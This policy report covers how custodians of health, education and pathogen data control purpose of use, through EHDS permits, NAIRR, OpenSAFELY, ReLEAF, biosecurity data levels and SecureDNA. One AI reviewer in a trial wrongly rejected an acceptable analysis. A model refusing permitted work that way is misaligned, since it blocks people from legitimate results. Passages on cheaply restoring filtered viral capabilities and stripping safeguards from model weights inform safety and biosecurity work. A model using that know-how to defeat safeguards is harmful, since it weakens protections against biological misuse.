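|---|---|
| Using data outside the terms of the permit | €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Using data for a prohibited purpose, taking out personal data or trying to identify patients | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

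For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the higher limit is €80 million. But if the company had a one in fifty chance of being caught, the fine for cheating would average at most €1.6 million, and a valuable product could easily earn more than that. The Commission's guidelines on enforcement are not due until March 2032, three years after the system opens.

Honest projects can change direction too. A company that wants to extend its work to heart disease must ask the access body to amend its permit. TEHDAS2 has asked the EHDS Board for further guidance on these changes. A series of small amendments could lead to the kind of purpose drift seen with Foresight.

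The rules are weakest once the model has left the environment. Suppose the company trains only the lung cancer model, as promised, and then sells it to an insurer, which runs it on its own customers' scans. The logs would show nothing wrong. Article 54 restricts what permit holders do with the data they obtained, and the insurer would have neither a permit nor that data. Other laws might stop the insurer, but the EHDS does not clearly do it. An access body could use its power to attach special conditions in advance, such as limits on who may buy or use the model.

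### Finland's experience with permits

Finland has had a similar system since 2020. Its permit authority, Findata, handles requests to combine data from several organisations or to use records from private health care. *Secondary Use of Health Data* (Vilpponen, Piirainen and colleagues, 2024) describes the Finnish system of permits and security requirements as centralised. The Finnish system has directly influenced the EU's plans. Juuti led the TEHDAS2 guidance on handling applications, *D6.3 Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats* (2026), while working at Findata.

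Under Finnish law, access to data can depend on whether a project is called research or development. A Swedish eHealth Agency presentation on Findata lists "development and innovations" as a permitted purpose, separate from scientific research. But Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's services portal, does not include development and innovation among the purposes for which researchers can get individual, pseudonymised records. A company that wants such records therefore has a reason to call its product development scientific research. The EHDS removes this incentive by including product development in purpose (e), so access bodies won't have to distinguish it from research.

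Finland introduced its law partly to save researchers time by having a single authority grant permission. They had previously needed permission from many separate organisations, which sometimes took years, according to *Usein kysyttyä* from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. But several groups complained that the law was unclear and difficult to apply, according to Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the secondary use*. The Finnish parliament has since voted for a reform covering applications, permits, anonymisation, costs and international cooperation, among other things.

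*European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) looks for an effect on research by comparing permit numbers before and after the new privacy rules. It counts permits from Finnish university hospitals between 2014 and 2023, and from Findata from 2020. It concludes that the rules reduced registry-based research, and presents Finland as a warning for the EHDS. Permit counts are an imperfect measure, because one Findata permit can replace several from separate hospitals, so a lower total need not mean less research. The pandemic, which began the year the law took effect, also disrupted research.

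Delays are common elsewhere too. *ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026), a paper on sharing educational data, cites Forster and colleagues' 2025 study of research across several European countries, which suggests that researchers should expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data, with large differences between places. *ReLEAF* also cites waits of 8 to 15 months at three British providers of health data.

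About half of the expected European wait therefore comes after reviewers have approved the purpose. Even if a government abolished the review, researchers would still wait six months for their data, so it would do better to speed up data preparation first. The European Patients' Forum fears that pressure for quicker permits will weaken ethical review in countries that take it seriously. Its French member, France Assos Santé, says independent evaluation in France already takes a reasonable time.

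Critics in Finland have mostly complained about delay, cost and unclear rules. Their experience is better evidence of how a permit system burdens honest researchers than of how well it catches dishonest ones.

### "Research" under the AI Act

A claim of research purpose also affects a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market. A university that trains a lung cancer model only for its own studies may therefore have no duties under the Act, while a company that sells the same model as a diagnostic tool will usually have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

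The EHDS counts both projects as scientific research, so the company could truthfully claim a research purpose in its permit application and still not qualify for the AI Act's exemption once it sold the model. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 set fixed dates for the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the duties will already apply when the EHDS opens for secondary use. Access bodies must cooperate with the AI Act's authorities where relevant. If a developer stated in its permit application that it was building a commercial product, the AI authorities could use that application to challenge a later claim that the model was only for research.

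## Sending code to the data: the NAIRR pilot, SafeInsights and OpenSAFELY

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the American counterpart of the UK's AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the research at US universities, started it as a pilot in January 2024. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners contribute computing time, data, models and software, and researchers apply for these through one website. In *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators who received resources in the first two and a half years.

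One part of the pilot, NAIRR Secure, is for research on sensitive data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, leads it with the Department of Energy (DOE). NAIRR Secure's main computing system works like a TRE, in that researchers bring their data and code to a protected machine. Some other projects, including one of the pilot's partners, leave the data where it is and move only the code.

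### What NAIRR Secure has provided

The secure track began with Summit, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had planned to retire at the end of 2023. The Department of Energy extended its life through October 2024 for the pilot (DOE, 2024). Researchers could also use Citadel, a system Oak Ridge developed with the Department of Veterans Affairs to analyse veterans' health records. Citadel now gives access to Frontier, another Oak Ridge supercomputer. Oak Ridge keeps each sponsor's patient data completely separate from other sponsors' data, according to the *Citadel User Guide* from OLCF, the laboratory's computing facility.

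Under OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, a project's members transfer their data, code and software libraries into protected storage. They can normally connect only from internet addresses the facility approved. This resembles a FRIDGE tenancy, except that Oak Ridge runs the protected system itself. SPI isolates projects from each other but does not depend on hiding them from the laboratory.

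The pilot's work on patient data includes:

- a project by Vanderbilt University and Oak Ridge, which was among the first 35 to receive computing time, according to Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024)
- an Oak Ridge project to automate the writing of cancer reports, which OpenMined's *One Year In* describes as using NAIRR Secure resources
- two demonstration projects with NCATS, an NIH research centre, one to generate synthetic data and one to help answer biomedical questions with a large language model.

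NIH's *2025 ODSS Funding for NCATS* records $500,000 for demonstration work of this last kind. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones, and the Oak Ridge cancer project relies on it too. If the imitation is good enough, other researchers may not need the real records. The published descriptions give aims and funding but include little about results, partly because the pilot was meant to work out what a full secure service would need, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*.

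In September 2026 the wider programme began to leave its pilot stage. NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas. The operations centre will set security requirements for users and for the organisations that supply machines, but it will not buy or run those machines itself. Neither NSF's announcement nor Bruch's article mentions NAIRR Secure, so the future of the secure track is unclear.

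### Publication as a check on use

American academics usually get supercomputer time through ACCESS, an NSF-funded programme that allocates time on machines at universities and research centres. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), that time is for "open research intended for publication" and for teaching. Researchers may use it only for work consistent with the goals in their approved request, and may not use it for financial gain. The lead researcher must vet everyone who joins the project.

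The NAIRR pilot's first call for proposals, in 2024, required more openness. Applicants described their work in three pages and left out anything proprietary, because staff from several sites would read it. The pilot then published each successful project's title, abstract and lead researcher on its website. Teams had to send updates after one and three months and a report at the end, and all results had to be "open and publishable".

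This provides some purpose-of-use assurance with little effort and without anyone inspecting what runs on the machine. Rivals and colleagues can check whether the eventual paper matches the abstract. A team that wants to hide its real aim has to write a misleading abstract, then either publish a matching paper or explain why it has none. But many honest projects also publish nothing, so a missing paper is weak evidence of misuse. Publication also comes too late to prevent any harm.

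The initial review does not make up for this either, because none of the 2024 criteria dealt with possible misuse of the results. They covered the fit with the call, the technical plan, the team's experience and the need for computing time. Applicants also had to declare any patient data or export-controlled code.

Openness works best as a check when the results are harmless to publish. In the invented hospital project, the ministry could read in advance that someone planned to link viral sequences to severity. But under the NAIRR rules, according to Columbia University, the team would also be expected to make its products public "to the extent possible", and one of those products would be a model that can rank altered viruses.

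### Researchers who take a copy

NIH runs or supports several controlled-access repositories of human genomes that take the opposite approach, letting approved researchers download sensitive data to their own university's computers. For any agreement signed or renewed since 25 January 2025, researchers must keep the data on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information outside the government's own computers. UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* explains that the rule also covers data derived from the original files. The lead researcher and the university both confirm that they comply, but they don't currently have to send NIH the evidence.

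In *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, Falvella (2026), NIH's chief information officer, argues that research institutions were easier targets than hospitals because until recently most had no specific security standard to meet. The main concern is foreign governments and criminals. In April 2025 NIH barred access from "countries of concern", and that September it set common standards for the repositories themselves. The argument about easier targets is plausible, but Falvella's figures for rising breaches and ransomware come from a 2020 report.

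Congress had already recognised that some universities would need help with such requirements. A 2022 law, U.S. Code's *Advanced computing*, required NSF to fund "secure computing enclaves" at three universities able to serve others nearby. It authorised up to $38 million for this but did not supply the money. NSF must report on the security benefits, but the law does not require it to assess whether the enclaves would help anyone check what researchers do.

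NIH's March 2025 rules for generative AI come closer to controlling what the data is used for. Researchers need NIH's approval before they use the data to train a generative model. NIH treats the trained model as derived data, so researchers may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must delete it when the project closes. A similar rule kept Foresight inside NHS England's environment, but here the model sits on a university's own machines and NIH has to trust the university to delete it. UK Biobank's experience with unconfirmed deletions is a reason for caution. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy to harmonise its controlled-access rules and invited comments until 18 March 2026.

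A researcher who has the data on the university's system can run any program on it, however secure that system is. Researchers lose this freedom when they send their code to the data's custodian instead.

### How the code travels

SafeInsights, the education research hub, is being built for data from online learning platforms. One partner is ASSISTments, which sets maths problems for schoolchildren. A study would go through these steps:

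1. The researcher reads the documentation and downloads a synthetic example dataset. It has the same kinds of columns as the real one.
2. The researcher writes a program and tests it on the synthetic data.
3. The platform's staff read the program and decide whether to accept it.
4. They run it on the real records, which stay on the platform's own system.
5. They check the totals or averages that come out and send them to the researcher.

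SafeInsights was still under development in June 2026, so its published example is a trial run on public data. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* used 390,509 answers from 4,743 students, with the analysis written as if it were going to a custodian. Its programs trained four models to predict whether a student would answer the next question correctly. The programs were designed to return only a score for each model, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Individual student records and the trained models would not need to leave the custodian.

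The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* argues that this approach could give policymakers findings in months instead of years. That forecast depends largely on how quickly each platform's staff can review code. The platforms are often companies with products to improve, and they might also hesitate to approve a study likely to show that their product doesn't work.

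OpenMined, a non-profit and partner in the NAIRR pilot, makes free software called PySyft for the same purpose. Ito and colleagues, who borrowed its structure for their own system, write that it pairs each real dataset with a mock version. Researchers group their requests into a project, describe its aims and attach code to each request. The custodian can then read the code, run it on the real data and approve the result for release.

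In the NAIRR pilot, OpenMined offers this software to groups of two or more researchers who want to study each other's data without handing it over. It also trains them to use the software and can provide credits for computing time. Its main project in the first year studied student retention (whether students stay enrolled) at Concordia University Wisconsin. The work involved records from more than one institution, all protected by FERPA, the federal student privacy law. OpenMined's *Two Years In* reports that the project finished in late 2025 and that its design now serves as a reference for others.

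OpenMined's summary describes "important milestones" but no findings about students. The project's completion suggests that universities can agree on an arrangement like this, which is hard when each has its own lawyers. It doesn't show how accurate the predictions were or whether a reviewer ever refused a program.

Predicting retention is also a good example of dual use in an unthreatening field. A university could use the predictions to offer struggling students extra tutoring, or to reject applicants who resemble past dropouts and so improve its published completion rate. The people reviewing the code would know which use the university intended, but they would also be its employees.

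OpenMined's next NAIRR project, with Indiana University, aims to remove identifying details from medical notes. It will run a small language model inside hardware enclaves, which OpenMined has also tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the proposals OpenMined receives involve health data. It also found that many researchers needed help to use its tools, so listing them on the NAIRR website was not enough.

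### OpenSAFELY and public code

In SafeInsights and PySyft, the custodian reads the researchers' code, and in OpenSAFELY everyone else can read it too. OpenSAFELY, run from the University of Oxford, lets researchers analyse the GP records of more than 50 million people in England. The detailed records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for GPs. Researchers develop their code on dummy data and submit it as a job, and only aggregate results leave.

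Its researchers disclose more than users of most other systems for health data:

- what the project is for and who is responsible for it
- the code, including the lists of medical codes that define each disease
- a public log of the jobs they ran on the real records, and when.

None of this reveals a patient's diagnosis, because the code contains instructions and no records. A line that selects people over 65 with diabetes is the same whether it finds ten patients or ten million. Other custodians tend to combine patients' confidentiality with researchers' confidentiality. OpenSAFELY comes closest to separating them, because it keeps patients' records private while making public what researchers do with them.

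The log also records how a study changed. If a team ran twenty versions of an analysis and published the one with the most striking result, a critic could find the other nineteen. If a study of COVID-19 began collecting data on an unrelated disease, the change would appear in a later version of the code. An approval committee that reads only the initial application would miss both.

Public code would be especially useful where the custodian employs the researchers, as in the invented hospital project. The ministry could hire a virologist to read the code, so it would not have to rely on the hospital group.

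Relying on published code has drawbacks. Teams can keep their code private for a limited time while they work, so a reader may see it only after the job has run. Rivals can copy a method once it is published. Most code will attract few careful readers, and an ordinary patient can't judge whether a statistical model is appropriate. Publishing code is a poor idea if the method is hazardous, since someone could run a program for finding dangerous mutations on their own data. In that case, review by a small group of cleared people would be safer than publication.

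The dummy data also limits what researchers can do. Ito and colleagues point out that OpenSAFELY does not generate it from real records, so it doesn't reproduce the patterns in them. This prevents leaks through the dummy data, but researchers have to decide what to look for without seeing those patterns. Ito and colleagues think medical researchers can manage because they often know roughly what to expect, while education researchers may not.

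### What a reviewer can learn from a program

How much code review reveals depends on the kind of program. Suppose the hospital group receives a request to find out which patients with the respiratory infection need intensive care. In simplified Python, the program might be:

```
adults = records[records.age >= 18]
model = logit("intensive_care ~ age + diabetes + vaccine_doses", adults)
export(model.coefficients)
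```

This is a logistic regression. It estimates four numbers, b₀ to b₃, in the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × diabetes + b₃ × doses

where p is the probability that a patient needs intensive care. If b₂ comes out at 0.69, diabetes roughly doubles the odds. The reviewer can see the question in the second line and knows before running the program that four numbers will come out. If the researcher replaced diabetes with religion, the reviewer would notice and could ask why.

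Now suppose another team wants to train a large neural network on the same patients and the viruses from their swabs:

```
model = Transformer(layers=16, width=1024)
for batch in records_and_viral_sequences:
    loss = next_item_error(model, batch)
    model.update(loss)
export(model.weights)
```

This program is only two lines longer, and a competent reviewer would understand every line. But the code describes a method of learning that could also train a model on recipes. It names no disease or outcome because the model, like Foresight, learns to predict whatever comes next in a record.

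| Question for the reviewer | Regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the program trying to find out? | How age, diabetes and vaccination relate to intensive care | Nothing specific |
| What will leave? | Four numbers | About 200 million numbers |
| Could the output contain a patient's record? | Very unlikely with thousands of patients | Possibly, and the code can't settle it |
| What could someone do with the output? | Estimate the risk for broad groups | Make predictions for new patients or altered viruses |

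The regression doesn't prove what it will be used for either, since an insurer might want the same four numbers to set prices. But an insurer would learn little more from them than from a published medical paper, so the reviewer can approve the program without being sure who will use the result.

For the neural network, the most useful line to review is the last one. If the team changed it to export only the model's accuracy on a set of test patients, the reviewer would no longer have to predict everything the weights could do. The SafeInsights rehearsal took this approach, and two of its four models were neural networks. The team would learn whether its method worked but would not get a model to use in a clinic. A team could still extract information a little at a time through repeated requests, so the custodian would have to limit requests or track what each team had received.

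The reviewer could also ask why the program needs the viral sequences. If the purpose is to predict which patients need a bed, the team could first test whether the sequences improve the forecast. If they don't, the custodian can leave them out, and the finished model won't be able to rank viruses. This is data minimisation, the "safe data" part of the Five Safes, and here it would reduce the risks of both misuse and privacy loss.

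Even for simple statistics, a reviewer needs to read the code as well as the output. Ito and colleagues warn that a dishonest researcher could submit a reasonable question and a normal-looking result with false labels. A column headed "coefficients" might contain patients' ages. Someone who reads the code can see where the numbers come from, which takes a minute for a short regression. In a neural-network project, the code can run to thousands of lines and load software or starting weights from elsewhere, which gives a dishonest researcher many more places to hide an instruction.

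### ReLEAF and review at the end

In ReLEAF, the system Ito and colleagues built in Kyoto for sharing school data, the first decision about access mostly doesn't depend on the purpose of the research. They object to the usual review of research plans because it can take many months, researchers struggle to plan an analysis of data they haven't seen, and approved researchers are trusted too much. The events at UK Biobank support the last objection.

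ReLEAF replaces that review with two stages. In the first, a researcher whose identity is known downloads and explores synthetic data without having to state a purpose. The team generates this data with differential privacy, using ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, a small allowance that slightly loosens the guarantee.

In the second stage, a researcher who wants to confirm a finding submits code to run on the real records. This stage includes a limited check of purpose. The researcher must state the project's objective and why it is in the public interest, and the reviewer checks that the analysis is relevant to that description and that the output contains nothing about an individual.

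The second stage matters because analyses of synthetic data often give the wrong result. In the team's earlier work, only 36 per cent of the analyses that researchers ran on synthetic data gave the same result on real data. But the real results have no added noise, so the mathematical guarantee no longer covers the whole process, as Ito and colleagues acknowledge, and protection depends partly on the reviewer.

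They tried the system with four graduate students, then six researchers, then 90 undergraduates. The six researchers made 40 requests, and the reviewer rejected 11, some because they risked revealing individuals and others because their projects had placeholder descriptions such as "test". The undergraduates made 203 requests, of which 13 failed. No one reported rejecting a request because its purpose was harmful, which is unsurprising because the trial was about study habits.

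Most of the researchers' requests took less than 30 minutes to review, and most of the undergraduates' took less than ten. But the reviewer did not read the undergraduates' code closely if the output was easy to interpret, so the lower figure assumes that nobody used false labels. Code length had no clear relationship with review time. Ito and colleagues suspect that the meaning of the analysis matters more, and the short neural-network program above is consistent with that.

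An AI reviewer also helped participants prepare their requests, but it made mistakes. It repeatedly rejected one researcher's analysis that the human reviewer later approved. It also approved a table that showed a single student in the least active group, which the human reviewer rejected. A custodian could reasonably use such a tool to catch simple errors before a person reviews the request, but not to decide whether to approve it.

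Letting people explore synthetic data first seems reasonable when the real data shows how 12-year-olds use a maths textbook. It would be much riskier for the hospital group's viral sequences. Differential privacy protects individual patients, but it is meant to preserve patterns that many of them share. If a mutation made thousands of people seriously ill, good synthetic data would reproduce that link, and better synthetic data would reproduce it more accurately. Under ReLEAF, a researcher could download that data before anyone asked what it was for. A custodian of hazardous data would therefore need to ask about purpose before the first download, even if no patient could be identified from the data.

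## Hazardous pathogen data: controlled environments for training biological AI

Custodians guard patient records to protect the patients. Some data about viruses needs guarding because a model trained on it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and the people harmed might have no connection with the data.

As with ReLEAF's synthetic data, the usual privacy techniques hide individuals but keep hazardous patterns, such as a link between a mutation and severe illness. An output checker in a hospital TRE would normally release a table showing that link. The custodian also can't tell safe projects from dangerous ones by the data they request, since a vaccine team and an attacker might both want to know how a virus evades the immune system. Only their purposes differ, so the custodian's main task is to establish each project's purpose.

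*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (February 2026) proposes controls that would apply before AI developers can train on such data. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), asks governments and research funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost everything else open. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed the safety of early genetic engineering.

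### Five levels of control

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data is likely to help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The safeguards become stricter at each level.

| Level | Data, in outline | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on how much each user can take |
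| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, for example in moving between species | Verified identity, hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, and work inside a TRE |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural ones | Screening in advance, and a TRE with extra checks such as facial recognition |

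In the invented hospital project, the medical records alone would be at level 0. Linking them to the viral sequences from the patients' swabs would probably raise the level to 3, because the combined file would show which versions of the virus make people most ill. A custodian can therefore create a hazardous dataset by joining two less hazardous files, and a rule that classified each file separately would miss this.

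The levels are based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more useful for building a dangerous model than its genetic sequence alone. The proposal acknowledges that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If larger models can generalise from sequences alone, the levels would need revision.

### What models lose without the data

The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, tested the underlying idea by leaving viral data out of training. Both models did worse on tests involving viruses. In a later study that shared some authors with the proposal, further training on viral data improved Evo 2, but nobody had a version trained on all the data to compare it with, so it was unclear how much of the lost ability had come back.

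*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) compares models of several sizes, each trained with and without viral proteins in the data. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained the models on protein sequences much as a developer trains a chatbot on text.

The models trained without viral proteins were worse at making predictions about viral proteins and about as good on everything else. The gap widened when the team scaled up the models. Those trained without viral data improved only about 36 per cent as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on non-viral proteins.

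But further training on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost ability, and even for the largest model this cost less than $80 in computing time. Someone who releases a model's weights therefore can't rely for long on having left the viruses out of its training data. AISI's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), notes that developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify open release.

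The result is more encouraging for controls on data. The $80 covers computing for someone who already has suitable data, which is realistic for the many viral sequences that are public. Maiwald and colleagues also found that a model generally couldn't make up for missing data on one family of viruses by learning from others. If the same is true of new laboratory measurements, restricting access to them could preserve a gap in models' abilities that cheap computing would otherwise close. Two of the researchers, Maiwald and Crook, also worked on the proposal, so a test by another group would be useful. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and no benchmark yet shows how that skill translates into a risk of harm.

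The study ran on Isambard-AI. The researchers deliberately restored a capability that a safeguard had removed, to test how strong the safeguard was. A host could not have told from reading the code whether they meant to test the safeguard or defeat it, because the training would have been the same. The evidence of a benign purpose came from outside the machine, from who the researchers were, what they published, and their decision to withhold the models, the filtered data and the code for retraining.

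### What the operator can see

Some of the proposed rules for TREs at levels 3 and 4 give the operator information about the work, while others only keep it contained.

| Requirement | What the operator learns | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machines with no inbound internet connection | Nothing about the research | The data and anything made from it |
| Control over which software researchers install | The tools they intend to use | Unapproved tools stay out |
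| Secure graphics processors inside the environment | How much computing a job uses | Training need not move elsewhere |
| Records of jobs and data access | Who ran what, and when | Nothing, until someone acts on the records |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | That a pattern of use is odd, without reading the content | Nothing, until someone acts on the alert |
| Automated risk scores for planned jobs | A warning based on the user, the data's origin and its similarity to controlled material | Jobs that score too high can be stopped |
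| Checks of outputs for hazardous content | What the researchers want to take out | Dangerous results |
| A ban on exporting weights trained on highly hazardous data | Nothing about why the team trained the model | The model |

The proposal also lists confidential computing at level 3, which would hide the raw data even from the system's administrators. This protects against a corrupt or careless employee, but it makes it harder for administrators to inspect the work at the level where knowing its purpose matters most. Level 3 also requires real-time risk scoring, so a program would have to examine work that people could not. According to the proposal, durably hiding sensitive data during research may be "very difficult or impossible".

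Some of the requirements were designed for patient privacy and fit viruses less well. For example, the proposal favors storing features derived from sequences, such as embeddings, instead of the sequences themselves. Derived features can protect a patient's privacy, but an embedding good enough to train a capable virus model probably retains much of what made the original sequence hazardous.

The proposal's working examples, including OpenSAFELY, show that many researchers can analyse data without taking a copy. They have not shown that a TRE can support very large training runs, which may need special clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company. A FRIDGE tenancy on Isambard-AI could supply the processors. But Bristol agrees not to look inside a tenancy, so the home TRE would have to do all the inspection, and it would need staff who understood both machine learning and virology.

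### Keeping the model inside

A ban on exporting the weights partly makes up for not knowing the purpose. A committee that releases the weights has to judge in advance what everyone who obtains a copy will do with them, and it can't reverse the release. If the weights stay in the TRE, the operator can decide about each use as it arises and reverse earlier decisions.

The hospital group could keep its severity model in-house and offer a forecasting service that accepts the record and swab of one registered patient at a time. This would serve clinicians, and the group could refuse accounts to insurers. With limits on each user and some proof that each sequence came from a real swab, the group could also prevent anyone from submitting thousands of altered sequences for ranking, without having to work out what users intend.

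However, the researchers inside can still use the model, and a dangerous fact about a virus can be short enough to memorise and take out, whereas the people selling UK Biobank data needed large files. Containment therefore prevents a tool from spreading more reliably than it prevents knowledge from spreading. To limit what insiders learn, the operator has to check their questions and the model's answers, which brings back much of the inspection that containment was supposed to replace.

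The proposal also seems to let some models leave the controlled environment. It bans the removal of models trained on "high-hazard content", but elsewhere it mentions safety tests before "model extraction" and guardrails that developers must accept. The exception may be meant for less hazardous models. For the most hazardous ones, added guardrails would be a poor substitute for a ban, because people with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, according to Maiwald and colleagues.

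Someone outside could also defeat containment by rebuilding the model. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether leading AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. As agents get better at this, an operator gains less by withholding only the code and weights. But an agent that can write the training program still needs the data, and new measurements of how viruses behave can require skilled laboratory work. This is the strongest reason to control the data as well as the model.

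### US policy in 2026

In December 2025, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a lead author of the proposal, asked Congress to have the White House science office, OSTP, create a "thoughtful and targeted framework for biological data controls" (Pannu, 2025). No federal framework for assessing the dual-use risks of biological training data existed in August 2026, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026).

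The closest federal rule had appeared a month earlier. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. It applies once a project plans to physically make or modify the agent. The policy would therefore allow training the hospital group's model, but not a plan to use its predictions to build a more harmful virus. It also makes OSTP responsible for convening a group to monitor AI developments, which is much less than Pannu had asked for.

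A data rule could, however, copy the policy's method of checking declarations. Researchers must attest in writing whether a project falls under the policy's definitions, and their institution must certify the application. An independent review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the "no" answers each year. A false answer can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Random audits would make careless or plainly false declarations riskier, but they wouldn't reveal a well-hidden purpose.

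Congress has also considered making data easier to obtain. NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by the national commission on biotechnology, describes a bill to create a single point of access to high-quality biological data, partly to help train AI models. The bill would cost $340 million over the first three years. Access controls would depend on how sensitive the data is, according to a local news report, Clarksville Now's *Van Epps, Auchincloss and Young launch effort to create biological data resource*. The bill could therefore accommodate the five levels, although neither source mentions them.

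Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend something close to the proposal, with national risk levels for biological data and faster access for researchers with recognised credentials. They want NIH to extend the system it uses for human genomes, where users can analyse the highest-risk data only in the cloud and can't freely download it. As of 16 November, Congress had passed no law giving regulators broad powers over AI in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). By then, the government had acted on a later step, the ordering of DNA.

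### How SecureDNA checks an order

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers supply. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, everyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. The standards agency NIST must write the standards and tests. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen orders (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

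Screening involves two secrets. A customer's sequence may be a valuable unpublished invention, and a full list of hazardous sequences could guide an attacker. SecureDNA is a free system that compares the two without showing either to the other side. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes its three parts: a program at the DNA company, a group of keyservers, and the hazard database. In simplified form, they work like this:

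1. The company's program divides the order into short pieces and converts each piece x into a number, H(x), using a public formula.
2. It chooses a random number r and sends H(x)^r to the keyservers. The result looks random, so the keyservers learn nothing about the piece.
3. The keyservers share a secret key k, and no single server has all of it. They return H(x)^(rk).
4. The program cancels its own r, which leaves H(x)^k, and sends this to the database.
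5. The database holds H(h)^k for every hazardous piece h. If two values are equal, the piece is on the list and the company is told of a match.

The real system uses very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work backwards to find r or k. A toy version keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let H(x) = 4, r = 3 and k = 5. The program calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends the 18 to the keyservers. They calculate 18⁵, which leaves 3. The program cancels r by calculating 3⁴, which leaves 12. This is also the remainder of 4⁵, so the program has the right code for its piece without learning the key or revealing the 4.

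A customer could try to discover the list by submitting many guesses. SecureDNA therefore gives each supplier a certificate, limits the rate of queries and can look for suspicious patterns of matches. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found structural weaknesses in how parts of the system authenticate each other and protect their messages.

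The company's program is fast enough even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. It handled more than 100 DNA letters a second, so a gene of 1,500 letters would take less than 15 seconds.

Screening can raise false alarms and miss real hazards. Chance matches should be rare because if the pieces were 40 letters long, for example, about 10²⁴ different pieces would be possible. A false alarm is more likely when a harmless organism shares a stretch of DNA with a dangerous relative. Misses are harder to count because a hazard that isn't on the list produces no alarm. The Congressional Research Service cites NIST's warning that AI might design dangerous sequences that current screening tools can't detect.

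### Why judging an AI workload is harder

SecureDNA checks whether a piece of DNA sequence is on a list. The result doesn't depend on who placed the order or what they intend, so a machine can produce it in seconds without a person reading the sequence. Experts do the difficult work beforehand, when they decide what belongs on the list.

Nobody could write an equivalent list for AI training, because the same program can serve a vaccine project or a weapons project. A trained model is also a new file that won't match anything already on record. Even if a secret comparison showed that a job used a level 4 dataset, the operator would still have to ask why. A DNA company can also wait to ship its physical product until the check is complete, but someone who has taken a copy of a model can run it anywhere.

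DNA screening still requires some judgements about purpose. Some laboratories need hazardous sequences to develop vaccines or tests, and SecureDNA gives them exemption tokens, which are digital permits for hazards that their local biosafety authority has approved. That authority must decide whether the laboratory has a good reason. The DNA company can see from the token that the hazards were approved, but it can't check whether the decision was sound.

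### Small laboratories, open science and who decides

A small laboratory could not afford to build a secure environment with enough processors to train large models. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared platform, and user fees would help cover its running costs. This would spare laboratories most of the building cost, but researchers would still lose time to applications, training and unfamiliar software.

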